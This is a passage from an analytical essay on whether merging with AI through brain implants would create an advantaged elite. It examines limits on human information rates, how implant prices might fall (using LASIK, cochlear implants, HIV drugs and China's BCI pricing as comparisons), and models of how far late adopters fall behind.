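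Other neuroscientists mostly accept the measurements, though some dispute how broadly they apply. Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Those higher rates matter more to someone who wants to control a robot body than to someone who wants to reason alongside an AI. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Anthony Zador said "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get past the limit, though he admitted that nobody knows why it exists.

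Musk could still be right, because the causes are unknown. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings is still possible. Jiang doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies and match their pace. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have similar frequencies.

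Jiang's other point seems to me the more damaging one for the idea of merger, so it is worth spelling out.

A recording device can pick up words that a person is about to say, but also words they are silently reading, considering or holding back. More electrodes pick up more of all these, and either the user or the AI still has to decide which ones the user means to express. If the user decides, the connection runs only as fast as the user's decisions. The AI can speed it up by acting without waiting, but only by leaving the user out of the decision.

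Paradromics accepts much of this, even though it has a commercial interest in high data rates. It advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second for its implant, a measure of the information the device collects. But the company's Matt Angle concedes that if human behaviour runs below 100 bits per second, a modem from 1959 could transmit anything a person wanted to do. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle gives two reasons for building fast implants anyway. The first is that an implant must collect more data than the message it extracts, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. The second is that people care about experience as well as results. Angle imagines a game in which the player shoots a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each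 decision is a single bit, but nobody would enjoy playing by saying "left" to a robot instead of taking the shot.

Both are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they aren't evidence that an implant would make its user more capable than a person with working hands.

Zheng and Meister's argument is limited because bits per second measure speed, not quality. A surgeon's decision whether to operate is one bit, however good the surgeon is. An implant that improved memory, concentration or judgement could therefore make someone much more capable even at 10 bits per second. Gordon and Seth discuss devices that would sustain attention or adjust mood. These seem a more likely route to an enhanced elite than Musk's, but no one has yet demonstrated them in healthy people.

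### What an implant would have to write

An implant could beat the limit on learning only by putting knowledge into the brain without the person reading, listening or practising. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised at full speed, day and night, for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than 4 gigabytes. At Musk's megabit per second, an implant could send that much in a little over eight hours. If the brain could absorb it, the objection's assumption about ability would be true.

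The brain has no separate place where a skill could be loaded like a file. Jiang argues that copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's cortex to another person's would work only if the pattern also suited the second person's hands, muscles, senses and past experience. Similarly, people learning to ride a bicycle acquire balance by wobbling and correcting themselves until brain and body work together. Stimulation might usefully make practice more efficient, but it would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts and abstract ideas into the brain, which would matter most for office work, science and politics.

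People who downloaded knowledge would still think about one thing at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. A brain interface alone would not give them that ability. Gordon and Seth think that even holding two conversations at once would probably require completely reorganising the mind, and perhaps the body too.

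Serruya (2026), in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, proposes a more ambitious device for an orthopaedic surgeon who lost much of his language when a stroke destroyed part of his left hemisphere. An ordinary speech implant cannot help him, because the tissue it would read from is gone. The proposed device is an external module, electronic or biological, that would do some of the missing tissue's computing and exchange signals with the rest of the brain in real time. Serruya argues that adding channels alone is like giving a solo violinist more strings after hearing that an orchestra makes richer music.

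The proposed test would use people who already have electrodes in their brains for epilepsy surgery. Researchers would connect them to modules ranging from simple rules to neural networks and living tissue, and compare how well each person did on everyday tasks. If a connection that only relayed signals restored the lost function, the problem was that signals weren't getting where they needed to go. The brain needed more computing capacity if performance improved only when the module did its own computing.

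This is only a plan, and Serruya warns that extra cortex may be useless without matching circuits deeper in the brain. But a module that could replace lost mental abilities might also add to normal ones. Such a device would deserve to be called a merger, and critics have most reason to worry about it. It is also much further off than the cursor control that Neuralink is testing.

### The same AI without surgery

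Until something like that exists, the fair comparison is between a person who uses an AI through an implant and a person who uses the same AI through a microphone. The table converts words to bits using Zheng and Meister's rule of five characters per word and one bit per character.

| How the person communicates | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant, faster user | 22 | 1.8 | Brown University |
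| Speech implant, 2023 | 78 | 6.5 | Gordon and Seth |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech at a pace comfortable for listeners | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |

A healthy person who swapped a microphone for one of these implants would communicate more slowly. Implants will improve, and could well become modestly faster than speech. They would also be silent and leave the hands free, and an AI that could detect fatigue or confusion might time its help better. People may pay for these advantages. But users would still receive the AI's answers through their eyes and ears, and the AI would be exactly as intelligent as the one available to people without implants.

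For the foreseeable future, the important divide is likely to depend on access to AI and have little to do with brain implants. A person with a strong model and no implant should easily outperform a person with an implant and a weak model.

Gordon and Seth warn that if enhancement implants work and stay expensive, the rich would gain an intellectual advantage on top of their money, possibly leading to a "cognitive divide" that keeps widening. They also describe an opposite danger, a "mental monoculture" in which everyone has an implant and learns to think in the way it handles best. Both could happen together if the rich had bespoke devices and everyone else had standardised ones. Almost none of this depends on the device being inside the skull, so the warning also applies to AI assistants sold by subscription, which people already use.

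### Does AI help the weak or the strong?

Access to AI would matter less for inequality if it helped weaker workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found this pattern in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with access resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The gain was around 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

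Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the reverse among small-business owners in Kenya, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs an AI mentor on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But it improved business performance by roughly 15 to 20 percent, depending on the draft of the paper, for owners who were already doing well, and lowered it by roughly 8 to 10 percent for those who had been doing badly.

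The difference between the two jobs probably explains much of this. The support agents faced recurring problems, and the assistant had learned from past conversations what good agents tend to say, so a novice could use an expert's answer. The entrepreneurs had to decide what to ask, which advice suited their business and whether they could afford to follow it. AI narrows the gap when it provides the skill a task needs, but can widen it when the task depends on the user's own judgement.

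Both experiments used systems far weaker than those of 2026. Better models may take over more of the judgement, which would help struggling shopkeepers catch up with successful ones. However, people without access can fall behind. New support agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. An employer choosing between two applicants would care about that difference, which arose without an implant.

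## Whether merger would become cheap

Hale (2026) points out in *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?* that nobody can yet buy a Neuralink implant and that people in the trials pay nothing for it. The objection assumes that when companies start selling such devices to healthy people, most people will be unable to afford them for a long time. Advocates of merger have had an answer for at least twenty years, and most of it comes from Kurzweil.

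### The price-decline reply

Kurzweil makes this argument most briefly in Press and Appearances' *Where tech and philosophy collide* (2009): "Technology is affordable only by the wealthy when it doesn't work very well." He says it costs very little by the time it works perfectly.

This rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. In 2011 a high-school student, David Gonzalez, wrote to him with a worry much like Harari's, and Kurzweil answered that the law implies "a 50 percent deflation rate in all information technologies" (*Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between ‘haves’ and ‘have nots’?*, Gonzalez and Kurzweil, 2011).

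Deflation of 50 percent means the same performance costs half as much a year later. Mobile phones are his standard example. Big Think quotes him as saying that a new smartphone is twice as good as one from two years earlier, for half the price. That is four times the performance per dollar in two years, which is equivalent to halving the price of the same performance every year.

Kurzweil also answers people who think even a few years' head start is unfair by arguing that early versions hardly work, so the rich get little for their money. Afflictor's *Nanobots Will Be Available To Everyone* reprints a CNN Money interview in which he said that only the rich have access to such technologies "at a point in time when they don't work". Brain implants fit this pattern even better than phones do. As Vance's profile of Arbaugh points out, the first Neuralink implant was by definition the worst the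 company would ever make, and it went to Arbaugh, whose family was not well off.

The reply is strongest for the kind of merger Kurzweil has in mind, which involves no surgery. In a 2024 interview with The Guardian, quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, he described nanobots, robots the size of molecules, that would enter the brain through its capillaries. If factories could make these by the trillion and people could take them like medicine, nearly all the cost would be in designing them, and a finished design costs almost nothing to copy. But nobody has built one. In 2011, Kurzweil told Gonzalez that computers would be the size of blood cells in about 20 years.

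So the reply depends on merger being an information technology, and critics should challenge that assumption. Kurzweil raised the objection himself in *Will Technology Help or Hinder the Gap Between the Haves and Have-Nots?* (Solman, 2012), saying "you can't eat your cell phone". He answered that 3D printing would soon make clothes and building parts at almost no cost, and that health and medicine had also become information technology. Solman published the interview in response to a reader whose 55-year-old neighbour had no health insurance and could not afford a smartphone. The neighbour had a nerve disease and used a wheelchair, so he was the kind of patient who might want a brain implant.

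*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* criticises Kurzweil for picking technologies that fit his curve and leaving out the many that don't. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) argues that recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the Pill. Messenger-RNA vaccines and gene editing have since undermined that claim, but the prices of the new treatments support the critics. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000, a faster fall than that of computer chips. Yet the first treatment to use CRISPR gene editing, approved in 2023 for sickle-cell disease, had a list price of $2.2 million in the United States. Sequencing only produces data, whereas the treatment involves removing the patient's cells, editing them, giving chemotherapy and putting the cells back, with weeks in hospital.

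### Phones and AI services

Kurzweil was right that phones would become cheap, but too optimistic about how soon. Motorola's first handheld mobile phone cost $3,995 in 1984 and allowed about half an hour of talk. The world did not have one mobile subscription for every two people until about 2008. In 2012 Kurzweil told Solman that all of the world's five to six billion mobile phones would be smartphones in a few years. A year earlier, he had told Gonzalez that most Africans with mobile devices would have smartphones within a couple of years. At the end of 2023, only about a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa were using the internet on a phone.

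In the 2024 interview, Kurzweil said that about three quarters of people had a mobile phone, and concluded that "this issue goes away over time". The gap does seem to be closing, but about a quarter of people still had no mobile phone forty years after the first handset. Internet access has a similar record. About three quarters of people were online in 2025, including more than nine in ten in rich countries but only about a quarter in the poorest.

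AI services are a better test because they are pure software, and anyone with an internet connection can use some version for free. Their price has fallen much faster than it would under Kurzweil's rule. Contrary Research reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, which means it halved about every three months. Hardware costs fell by only about 30 percent a year, so most of the saving came from better models and software.

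In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that a technology took about a decade to go from expensive early use to near-universal use, and he expected this delay to shrink to two or three years by 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with a free version, but three years later most people were not using generative AI. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25 percent of working-age people in the richer countries of the global North were using it, compared with 14 percent in the global South. Generative AI may well have spread faster than any earlier technology, but people still need a phone, an internet connection and electricity to use a free service, and it has to work in their language.

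Harari's point about a rising baseline applies here too, because the halving price is for a fixed level of performance. The first iPhone cost $499 in 2007, and the best ones now cost more than $1,000, though they do far more. In December 2024, when GPT-3.5-level output had become almost free, OpenAI added a $200-a-month subscription above its existing $20 one.

Joseph Ting, who taught clinical research methods at Queensland University of Technology, raised this objection with Kurzweil. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014), Ting accepted that phones had spread everywhere, but compared the latest iPhone with a Nokia that could not reach the internet. He argued that both kinds of phone get better but the gap between them remains. He expected the same of enhancements, with companies pricing the best ones for the super-rich. Kurzweil's reply, if he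 made one, is not in the exchange. Elsewhere he partly agreed, telling Solman that wealthier people would have "more unique forms of proprietary information", while free versions would raise the minimum standard for everyone.

### HIV drugs

Kurzweil also counts medicines as information technology, and gives the drugs that control HIV as his example. These did become cheap. When combination treatment arrived in 1996, it cost $10,000 or more per patient per year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350 a year, and large international buyers now pay less than $50.

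The price of HIV drugs stayed around $10,000 for most of the period from 1996 to 2001 and then collapsed. It ended close to the $310 that Kurzweil's rule of halving every year would predict, but it didn't fall steadily. It collapsed because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves, so its manufacturers could copy the drugs. Campaigners, competition between manufacturers and bulk purchasing also helped bring the price down. Without them, it might have stayed high for many more years, however much chemistry improved.

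Treatment did not reach half of all people living with HIV until about 2016, some 20 years after it became available in rich countries and 15 years after Cipla's offer. Someone still had to pay for the drugs and for the clinics that delivered them. Kurzweil has called it tragic that rich countries did not do more to share the drugs with poor ones, and that millions of people died as a result. The HIV drugs are a large exception to the rule that prices fall by themselves.

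The HIV record is partly encouraging for merger, because it shows that a government can quickly lower a high price that reflects a patent if it wants to (why governments have wanted to is a matter of bargaining power). But implants are harder to copy and administer than pills, because they must be made in a clean factory and the patient needs an operation.

### What Musk expects an implant to cost

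Musk's version of merger does involve an operation. BloombergQuint's *Elon Musk Unveils Brain Computer Implanted in Pigs* reports that at Neuralink's 2020 demonstration he expected the procedure's price to start high and fall to "a few thousand dollars". According to Strategic Finance's *A Revolutionary Brain Chip*, this price was to include the surgery, and the procedure was to be comparable to LASIK (laser eye surgery) in safety, comfort and cost.

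LASIK is a difficult case for anyone who expects prices to halve every year. It uses computers and lasers, patients usually pay for it themselves, and clinics compete hard for them. It has become safe, quick and common, but its price has not fallen the way phone prices have. In the United States it costs roughly $2,000 an eye, about what it cost in 2000. That is cheaper after inflation, but if the price had halved every year, it would now be a fraction of a cent.

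Neuralink's internal estimates were higher than Musk's target. *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials*, a Becker's Spine article relaying a Bloomberg report from November 2023, puts the cost of each operation at $10,500 for exams, parts and labour, and the expected cost to insurers at $40,000. As that gap suggests, a company whose costs fall does not have to lower its price, though it will if it has competitors or can earn more by selling to many people than to a few.

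The same estimates included 11 operations in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 79 in 2026, a total of 117, and more than 22,000 by 2030. The actual total by November 2026 was a little over 30. The shortfall matters for price because falling prices usually depend on rising volume.

Musk plans to make brain implants cheap by automating the surgery. According to Freethink's *Watch a Neuralink robot insert electrodes into a dummy brain*, he wants the robot to make the incision, open the skull, insert the electrodes and close up again. In a 2022 demonstration, the robot took about 15 minutes to insert 64 threads, each with 16 electrodes, into a gelatinous dummy brain. Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants* reports that the company is now moving towards an almost entirely automated procedure. In its investor research piece *Neuralink shifts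 to consumer electronics scaling*, Sacra thinks surgeons' time would stop being the main limit if the implant's cost fell to $1,000 or $2,000 and the operation became fast enough for outpatients. But the chip, the robot and the decoding software would all have to get cheaper together. Experts told Scientific American that a LASIK-like procedure for anyone who wants it was a long way off.

### An illustration

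How far the price of an implant falls depends heavily on the parts that are not electronics. Suppose a complete implant costs $50,000. In the future Kurzweil describes, the whole price halves every year, not just the price of the electronics, and it reaches $500 in about 6.6 years (log₂ 100).

Now suppose that only $10,000 of the bill is electronics. The other $40,000 pays for surgery, the hospital and follow-up, and falls by 2 percent a year. The cost after *t* years is:

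10,000 × 0.5ᵗ + 40,000 × 0.98ᵗ

After seven years the electronics cost $78 and everything else costs about $34,700. The patient's total has fallen by less than a third, to about $34,800, even though the electronics are almost free. If each cost kept falling at its current rate, the total would take more than 200 years to reach $500.

The result depends heavily on the 2 percent figure, which is an assumption. The table shows what happens if robots reduce the cost of surgery and care by 20 percent a year, and what happens if there is no surgery and the user pays $2,000 for fitting and training.

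| Invented case | Electronics at the start | Everything else at the start | Yearly fall in everything else | Total after seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cost behaves like electronics | $50,000 | $0 | – | $390 |
| Surgery and care get cheaper slowly | $10,000 | $40,000 | 2% | $34,800 |
| Robots make surgery and care much cheaper | $10,000 | $40,000 | 20% | $8,500 |
| No surgery | $10,000 | $2,000 | 2% | $1,800 |

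Musk's "few thousand dollars" is possible in the third case, but it would take about ten years of steady 20 percent annual cuts, starting from whenever the robot can do the whole job. The fourth case explains the interest in interfaces that stay outside the skull. If the ultrasound device that Merge Labs is exploring worked as a headset, shops could sell it, and its price might change much more like a phone's. But the protein meant to strengthen its signal has to get into the brain somehow. If that takes a gene therapy, the cost of the therapy could replace the cost of surgery.

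People can already buy a headband that reads brain waves for a few hundred dollars, but it picks up far too little to count as merger, so its price doesn't settle whether merger would become cheap. Synchron's electrode is an intermediate option, which a doctor threads into the brain through a blood vessel. The procedure doesn't require opening the skull or using a special robot, and hospitals already do similar ones to treat strokes, but it still requires a doctor, an operating room and aftercare.

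### Cochlear implants

The closest precedent for a mass-market brain implant is the cochlear implant. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first one in 1984, the year Motorola's first handheld mobile phone went on sale. Since then the external processor has shrunk from a box worn on the belt to something that fits behind the ear, and the sound has become much better. In the United States, an implant with surgery and fitting still commonly costs $30,000 to $50,000, and sometimes much more. About a million people worldwide have had one. Even in the United States, where insurers usually pay, fewer than one in ten of the adults who could benefit has an implant.

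Price is only part of the reason for that. Many people never get a referral, and others don't want an operation on their heads. But even after 40 years of better and cheaper chips, cochlear implants have not become cheap the way phones have. The chips were never most of the cost, and only a few companies make the implants. Each sells tens of thousands a year, while phone makers sell hundreds of millions of phones.

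In late 2024 the Chinese government negotiated a national bulk purchase of cochlear implants, and the price of a set fell from more than 200,000 yuan to about 50,000. The manufacturers accepted the lower price in return for guaranteed sales, so much of what patients had been paying was not the cost of making the device. Because the price fell without an engineering breakthrough that year, the case counts against Kurzweil's explanation of why prices fall. It also suggests that negotiation can lower prices without new technology.

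### China's prices for brain interfaces

China has started to do something similar for brain–computer interfaces (BCIs). In March 2025, its National Healthcare Security Administration created standard hospital billing items for implanting an invasive BCI, removing it, and fitting a non-invasive one (Zhao, 2025). Provinces then set their own maximum prices. Hubei was first, with maximums of 6,552 yuan (about $900) for implantation, 3,139 for removal and 966 for non-invasive fitting (CGTN, 2025). Beijing and Zhejiang later set similar ones.

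Sixth Tone reports that the first operation billed under the scheme, at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, cost 6,552 yuan, all paid by research funds. That fee does not include the implant, so it doesn't show that a brain implant already costs less than LASIK.

The full bill became clear in July 2026, when Huashan Hospital in Shanghai carried out the first commercial operation with NEO, the device that China's regulator had cleared in March. NEO sits on the membrane around the brain, detects when a paralysed person is trying to grasp something, and inflates a glove that closes the hand. *40万元临床应用！华山医院完成上市植入式脑机接口手部运动功能代偿系统首方* (张, 2026) gives the device's price as about 400,000 yuan (somewhat under $60,000), about sixty times Hubei's fee for implanting it. After insurance, the patient has to pay more than 300,000 yuan, which is around seven years of average disposable income in China.

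These proportions reverse those in the illustration, where surgery and care made up most of the cost. If NEO's whole price halved every year while the surgical fee fell by 2 percent, the total would fall to about 9,000 yuan in seven years, so on these numbers Kurzweil looks right.

One reason to doubt that merger would become cheap is that a capped fee limits what the hospital may charge, whatever the operation costs to perform, and leaves out much of the work. 虎嗅网's *全球首例！中国脑机接口落地，370万名脊髓损伤患者迎来新希望* (2026) reports that patients need six hours of rehabilitation training a day for at least a month, while a team keeps adjusting the algorithm to their brain signals. According to the article, shortages of neurosurgeons, rehabilitation staff and factory capacity will probably limit the device's spread. China has more than 3.7 million people with spinal cord injuries, and *上海开出脑机接口首张处方，花40万在大脑里装个“芯片*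 (丁, 2026) reports that about 58 hospitals had a BCI ward, centre or clinic by May 2026.

The other reason is that NEO's price of 400,000 yuan covers more than its electronics. 周's *手握脑机接口“全球首证”冲上市，博睿康距离盈利还有多远？* (2026) reports that when its maker, Neuracle (博睿康), updated its prospectus in September, it had sold 13 devices, implanted eight and taken about 70 provisional orders. The company spent 187 million yuan on research and development from 2023 to 2025. Not all of that went on NEO, but if it had, it would come to about 14 million yuan for each device sold so far, or less than 2,000 yuan each if spread over 100,000 devices. A brain implant can therefore become much cheaper without any improvement in the chip, provided that a great many people buy one. At present almost nobody can, and 虎嗅网's *“脑机接口进医保”，医院门诊挤满了想试一试的人* (2026) reports that doctors turn away about 90 percent of the patients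 who come to BCI clinics because they don't meet the medical criteria.

Healthy buyers could provide the missing sales volume, since there are billions of healthy people. This is probably the best argument that enhancement would be cheaper than treatment. But the price would fall only once healthy people bought in large numbers, and they won't do that until the device is cheap, safe and clearly better than a phone.

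The Chinese government is trying to get BCIs to patients faster. Shanghai's city-backed supplementary insurance covers up to 150,000 yuan of materials for BCI surgery, though 虎嗅网's *博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股，如何让3000万患者用得起才是关键* (2026) still calls cost the main obstacle to wide use. 郭's *国家医保局：让优质脑机科创技术更快惠及患者* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Healthcare Security Administration moved pricing earlier, so that provinces can give pricing guidance while a device is still in clinical trials. Jiang Changsong, a professor at Capital Medical University, told China Daily that a clear price benchmark also helps companies, because they can calculate when their research will pay off and investors are more willing to commit.

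Governments can set prices for brain interfaces, and China has already capped the surgeon's fee. It has not capped the price of the device, which is 400,000 yuan and makes up nearly all of the bill. The cochlear purchase suggests that it could lower that price too once several manufacturers compete. Caixin Global's *China Fast Tracks Pricing Approvals for New Medical Technologies* (2026) reports a smaller success with artificial hearts, where the cost of surgery fell from 1 million yuan to 700,000. But all of these policies are for patients. A health insurer would need a different reason to pay for improving a healthy man's memory than the obvious one it has for restoring a paralysed man's grip.

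### Upkeep

A low purchase price does not help much if the device needs lifelong maintenance from a company that may not survive, as the Argus II showed. This retinal implant, made by the Californian company Second Sight, used 60 electrodes to stimulate the retina based on pictures from a camera on a pair of glasses. It let people who had been blind for years make out doorways, kerbs and moving shapes. The implant cost about $150,000, excluding surgery, and more than 350 people received one.

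Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly ran out of money. Users could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. Some users' implants failed and stayed off, and they had to choose between leaving the dead device in the eye and having another operation to remove it. They or their insurers had already paid for the implants, so a lower price for new ones could not have helped them.

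Rapid progress makes this worse. Phones improve so fast in large part because people quickly throw away old models and replace them. If brain implants became obsolete as quickly, users would need a new operation every few years. Scar tissue can also weaken the signal until the implant has to be replaced, and Hubei's price list includes an entry for removal. According to 虎嗅网's report on the BCI clinics, hospitals are still working out who looks after devices once a trial ends.

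Users would also have to pay for upkeep. In the slow case of the illustration, surgery and care still cost about $35,000 after seven years. If an implant lasts ten years, keeping one costs $3,500 a year for as long as the user wants to stay merged, not counting any subscription to the AI it connects to. A manufacturer could avoid some of this cost by implanting simple electrodes and keeping everything that ages quickly outside the head, as cochlear implants do. Users could then upgrade the computer without surgery, though the number and position of the electrodes would still limit what it could do.

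### What would become cheap

The AI model, the software that decodes brain signals and the chips that run them all get cheaper roughly as Kurzweil says. They are expensive to design but cheap to copy, so the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. The costs of opening a skull, keeping a room sterile, training the user and treating infections years later don't fall as quickly, because each patient needs skilled people's time. Robots may eventually change that, but LASIK suggests that automation alone can still leave a procedure costing thousands of dollars. The implant itself is somewhere in between. Its price could fall a long way with volume, competition or a determined government, but the cochlear implant shows that without them it can stay high for decades.

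The objection's assumption about price is reasonable for a surgical implant. A device for healthy people might be on sale in rich countries at Musk's target price of a few thousand dollars in the 2040s, if the surgical robot works and many people want the implant. That looks unlikely within ten years, and most people in the world still couldn't afford it. This forecast could be much too pessimistic if an interface needed no surgery.

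The assumption that most people couldn't afford merger is mostly false for AI itself, at least for models a year or two behind the best. Most people can't afford an implant, but so far they would lose less by going without one than by going without AI, which is a problem for the objection. Until implants become more useful, the most important price is what companies charge for their best models.

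## Whether late or lower-grade users would catch up

The objection still holds if prices fall and everyone who wants to merge with AI can eventually afford it, but the people who merged first stay ahead. Whether they do depends on the adoption lag, which is the time between the first users and most people getting a technology, and on how much the technology improves in the meantime.

### Kurzweil's assumptions

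Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that once machine intelligence had a foothold in the brain, its capability would at least double every year. He also predicted that adoption would lag by only two or three years. He meant this as reassurance, but it is less reassuring if capability doubles every year.

Give the first device a capability of 1. After *t* years, the newest device has a capability of 2ᵗ. People who get every device *L* years late have 2ᵗ⁻ᴸ, so early users are ahead by a factor of:

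2ᵗ ÷ 2ᵗ⁻ᴸ = 2ᴸ

The *t* cancels out, so the ratio stays the same however many years pass. Early users are always four times as capable as late users with a two-year lag, eight times with a three-year lag, and about a thousand times with a ten-year lag. Late users never catch up because their capability grows at the same proportional rate as that of early users. The absolute gap keeps growing. With a two-year lag, it is 3 after two years (4 minus 1) and 768 after ten (1,024 minus 256).

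Kurzweil is right that early versions hardly work, but this limits the gap only for the first few years. Suppose an unaided brain counts as 1, the first device adds 1 percent to it, and that addition doubles every year. If late users are two years behind, early users are 22 percent more capable after five years, about three times as capable after ten, and almost four times after fifteen. The head start therefore matters most once everyone has a good device, which is when Kurzweil expects the problem to have gone away, because early users' devices are still two years more advanced.

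A much shorter lag would solve this. With a six-month lag, early users would be only 1.4 times as capable, and with a one-month lag, only 6 percent more capable. But Kurzweil also thinks that progress is speeding up, and the gap depends on how many doublings fit into the lag. If the lag and the doubling time both halve, the gap stays fourfold.

Four times the capability does not necessarily produce four times the results. An accountant with a computer four times as fast does not do four times as much accounting. If each doubling of capability improves a person's work by roughly the same amount, people with a two-year head start would keep a constant lead of two such improvements, much like the lead Harari described.

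### When the gap closes or widens

Capability may not double every year, so the table compares that assumption with two others. In one, progress levels off, with capability closing half of the remaining distance to a ceiling each year. In the other, early users turn their advantage into faster upgrades, so their capability doubles every 12 months while late users' capability doubles every 15. All three cases start with a lag of two years.

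| Invented case | Early users' lead after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles every year for everyone | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Progress levels off | 1.1 times | Almost none | None |
| Early users also upgrade faster | 6 times | 12 times | 49 times |

There is some evidence that gains level off, at least for methods that work on the brain itself. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, the Oxford researchers Bostrom and Sandberg estimated that most biomedical methods of their day improved performance on typical tests by 10 to 20 percent at most. On Kurzweil's curve, a 20 percent gain would take about three months. Bostrom and Sandberg also suggest that it may be easier to help people who score low than people whose brains already work near their biological best, and cite drug studies that tentatively support this. If so, enhancement could narrow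 the gap between the gifted and everyone else even while the rich get it first.

An AI system outside the skull has no such biological ceiling, so the second case fits the human half of a merged mind much better than the machine half. If Zheng and Meister are right that people can exchange only about ten bits per second with any machine, better implants will soon stop helping, and any lasting gap between users will come from the AI they connect to.

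The third case depends on early users being able to turn their ability into better access. They could do this through money, since people who earn more can replace their devices more often, or through politics. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that supporters of enhancement would win any public debate about it, because enhanced people would be much better at debating. He seems to have meant this as good news, but enhanced people would presumably also win the debate about whether to pay for everyone else's upgrades.

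### A lag of 64 days

Real lags can be much shorter than two years. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send emails and buy things for a user. At first only customers on its Pro and Business Premium plans could have one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*), and the cheapest individual plan with Dots cost $100 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). By 20 November OpenAI was testing them with subscribers who pay $20 a month (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*). It opened them to that whole tier on 2 December, about two months after the launch.

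The cheaper tier was 64 days behind the more expensive one. If capability doubled every year, the people who paid more would have been about 13 percent ahead.

This is good evidence for Kurzweil. OpenAI told reporters that it could offer Dots more widely because its models had become more efficient, and said that its new GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The company also used the two months to make Dots more reliable with help from Pro customers, so people on the cheaper plan skipped the version with the most faults. A two-month head start with an unreliable assistant is unlikely to create a ruling class.

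But 64 days is only how long OpenAI made its $20 subscribers wait. Most people in the world don't pay for any AI service and are still waiting. Customers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland had to wait until 2 December no matter how much they paid, and Forlini suggests that strict privacy laws could be the reason.

### Lower grades of the same thing

On the day it launched Dots, OpenAI also introduced a $500-a-month plan with its highest usage allowance and a version of Codex, its coding agent, that runs eight times faster. It cut the allowance on its $200 plan without cutting the price. So a new feature was on its way down to cheaper plans while the top of the price list moved up. (Even the $500 plan does not buy the best AI there is, because laboratories keep some models to themselves.)

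The lag model also works for differences in quality. An eightfold difference is three doublings, so on Kurzweil's assumption of annual doubling, it puts the user of the cheaper version three years behind, even if both versions came out on the same day. That overstates the gap in the Codex case, since a faster agent only delivers the same program sooner. But someone who can test eight designs in the time a competitor tests one will often end up with the better design.

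After Kurzweil gave a talk in Seattle, a VentureBeat journalist raised a more extreme version of this worry with him. Kurzweil had predicted that people in the 2030s would connect their brains to the cloud and rent extra thinking capacity there, as companies now rent servers. The journalist asked what would happen if a billionaire could rent vastly more than an ordinary person. Kurzweil did not think this would be a problem, and said that a girl in Africa with a $30 smartphone already has access to the world's knowledge. The journalist was not persuaded, and wondered whether the very rich might multiply their brainpower by 1,000 while the poor multiplied theirs by 5 or 10. A gap between 1,000 and 10 equals a lag of more than six years.

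Phones are a poor guide to whether late or lower-grade users would catch up, because there is a limit to how much one person can gain by spending more on them. A billionaire's phone is about as good as a dentist's, and owning a hundred of them would not help. A person who merges with AI through rented computing power can always rent more, and a thousand times the money buys roughly a thousand times the computing. This kind of merger would allow a much larger gap than the one between good and cheap phones in the letters between Ting and Kurzweil.

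The value of the extra computing depends on the task. Beyond some point, it doesn't help someone plan a holiday or understand a medical diagnosis. But it could matter a great deal in a lawsuit or on a stock market, where a slight advantage over the other side can decide who gets the money.

### Early users with old implants

With surgical implants, early users rather than late ones could be left behind, because they may be unable to upgrade. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, points out that most writers on enhancement assume people will be able to update their enhancements as they update their phones. But an operation can leave scar tissue or damage the nerves that a later device would need. Some devices may work well only if the brain learns to use them in early childhood, as with cochlear implants for children born deaf. And people who have spent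 their savings on one implant may be unable to afford another.

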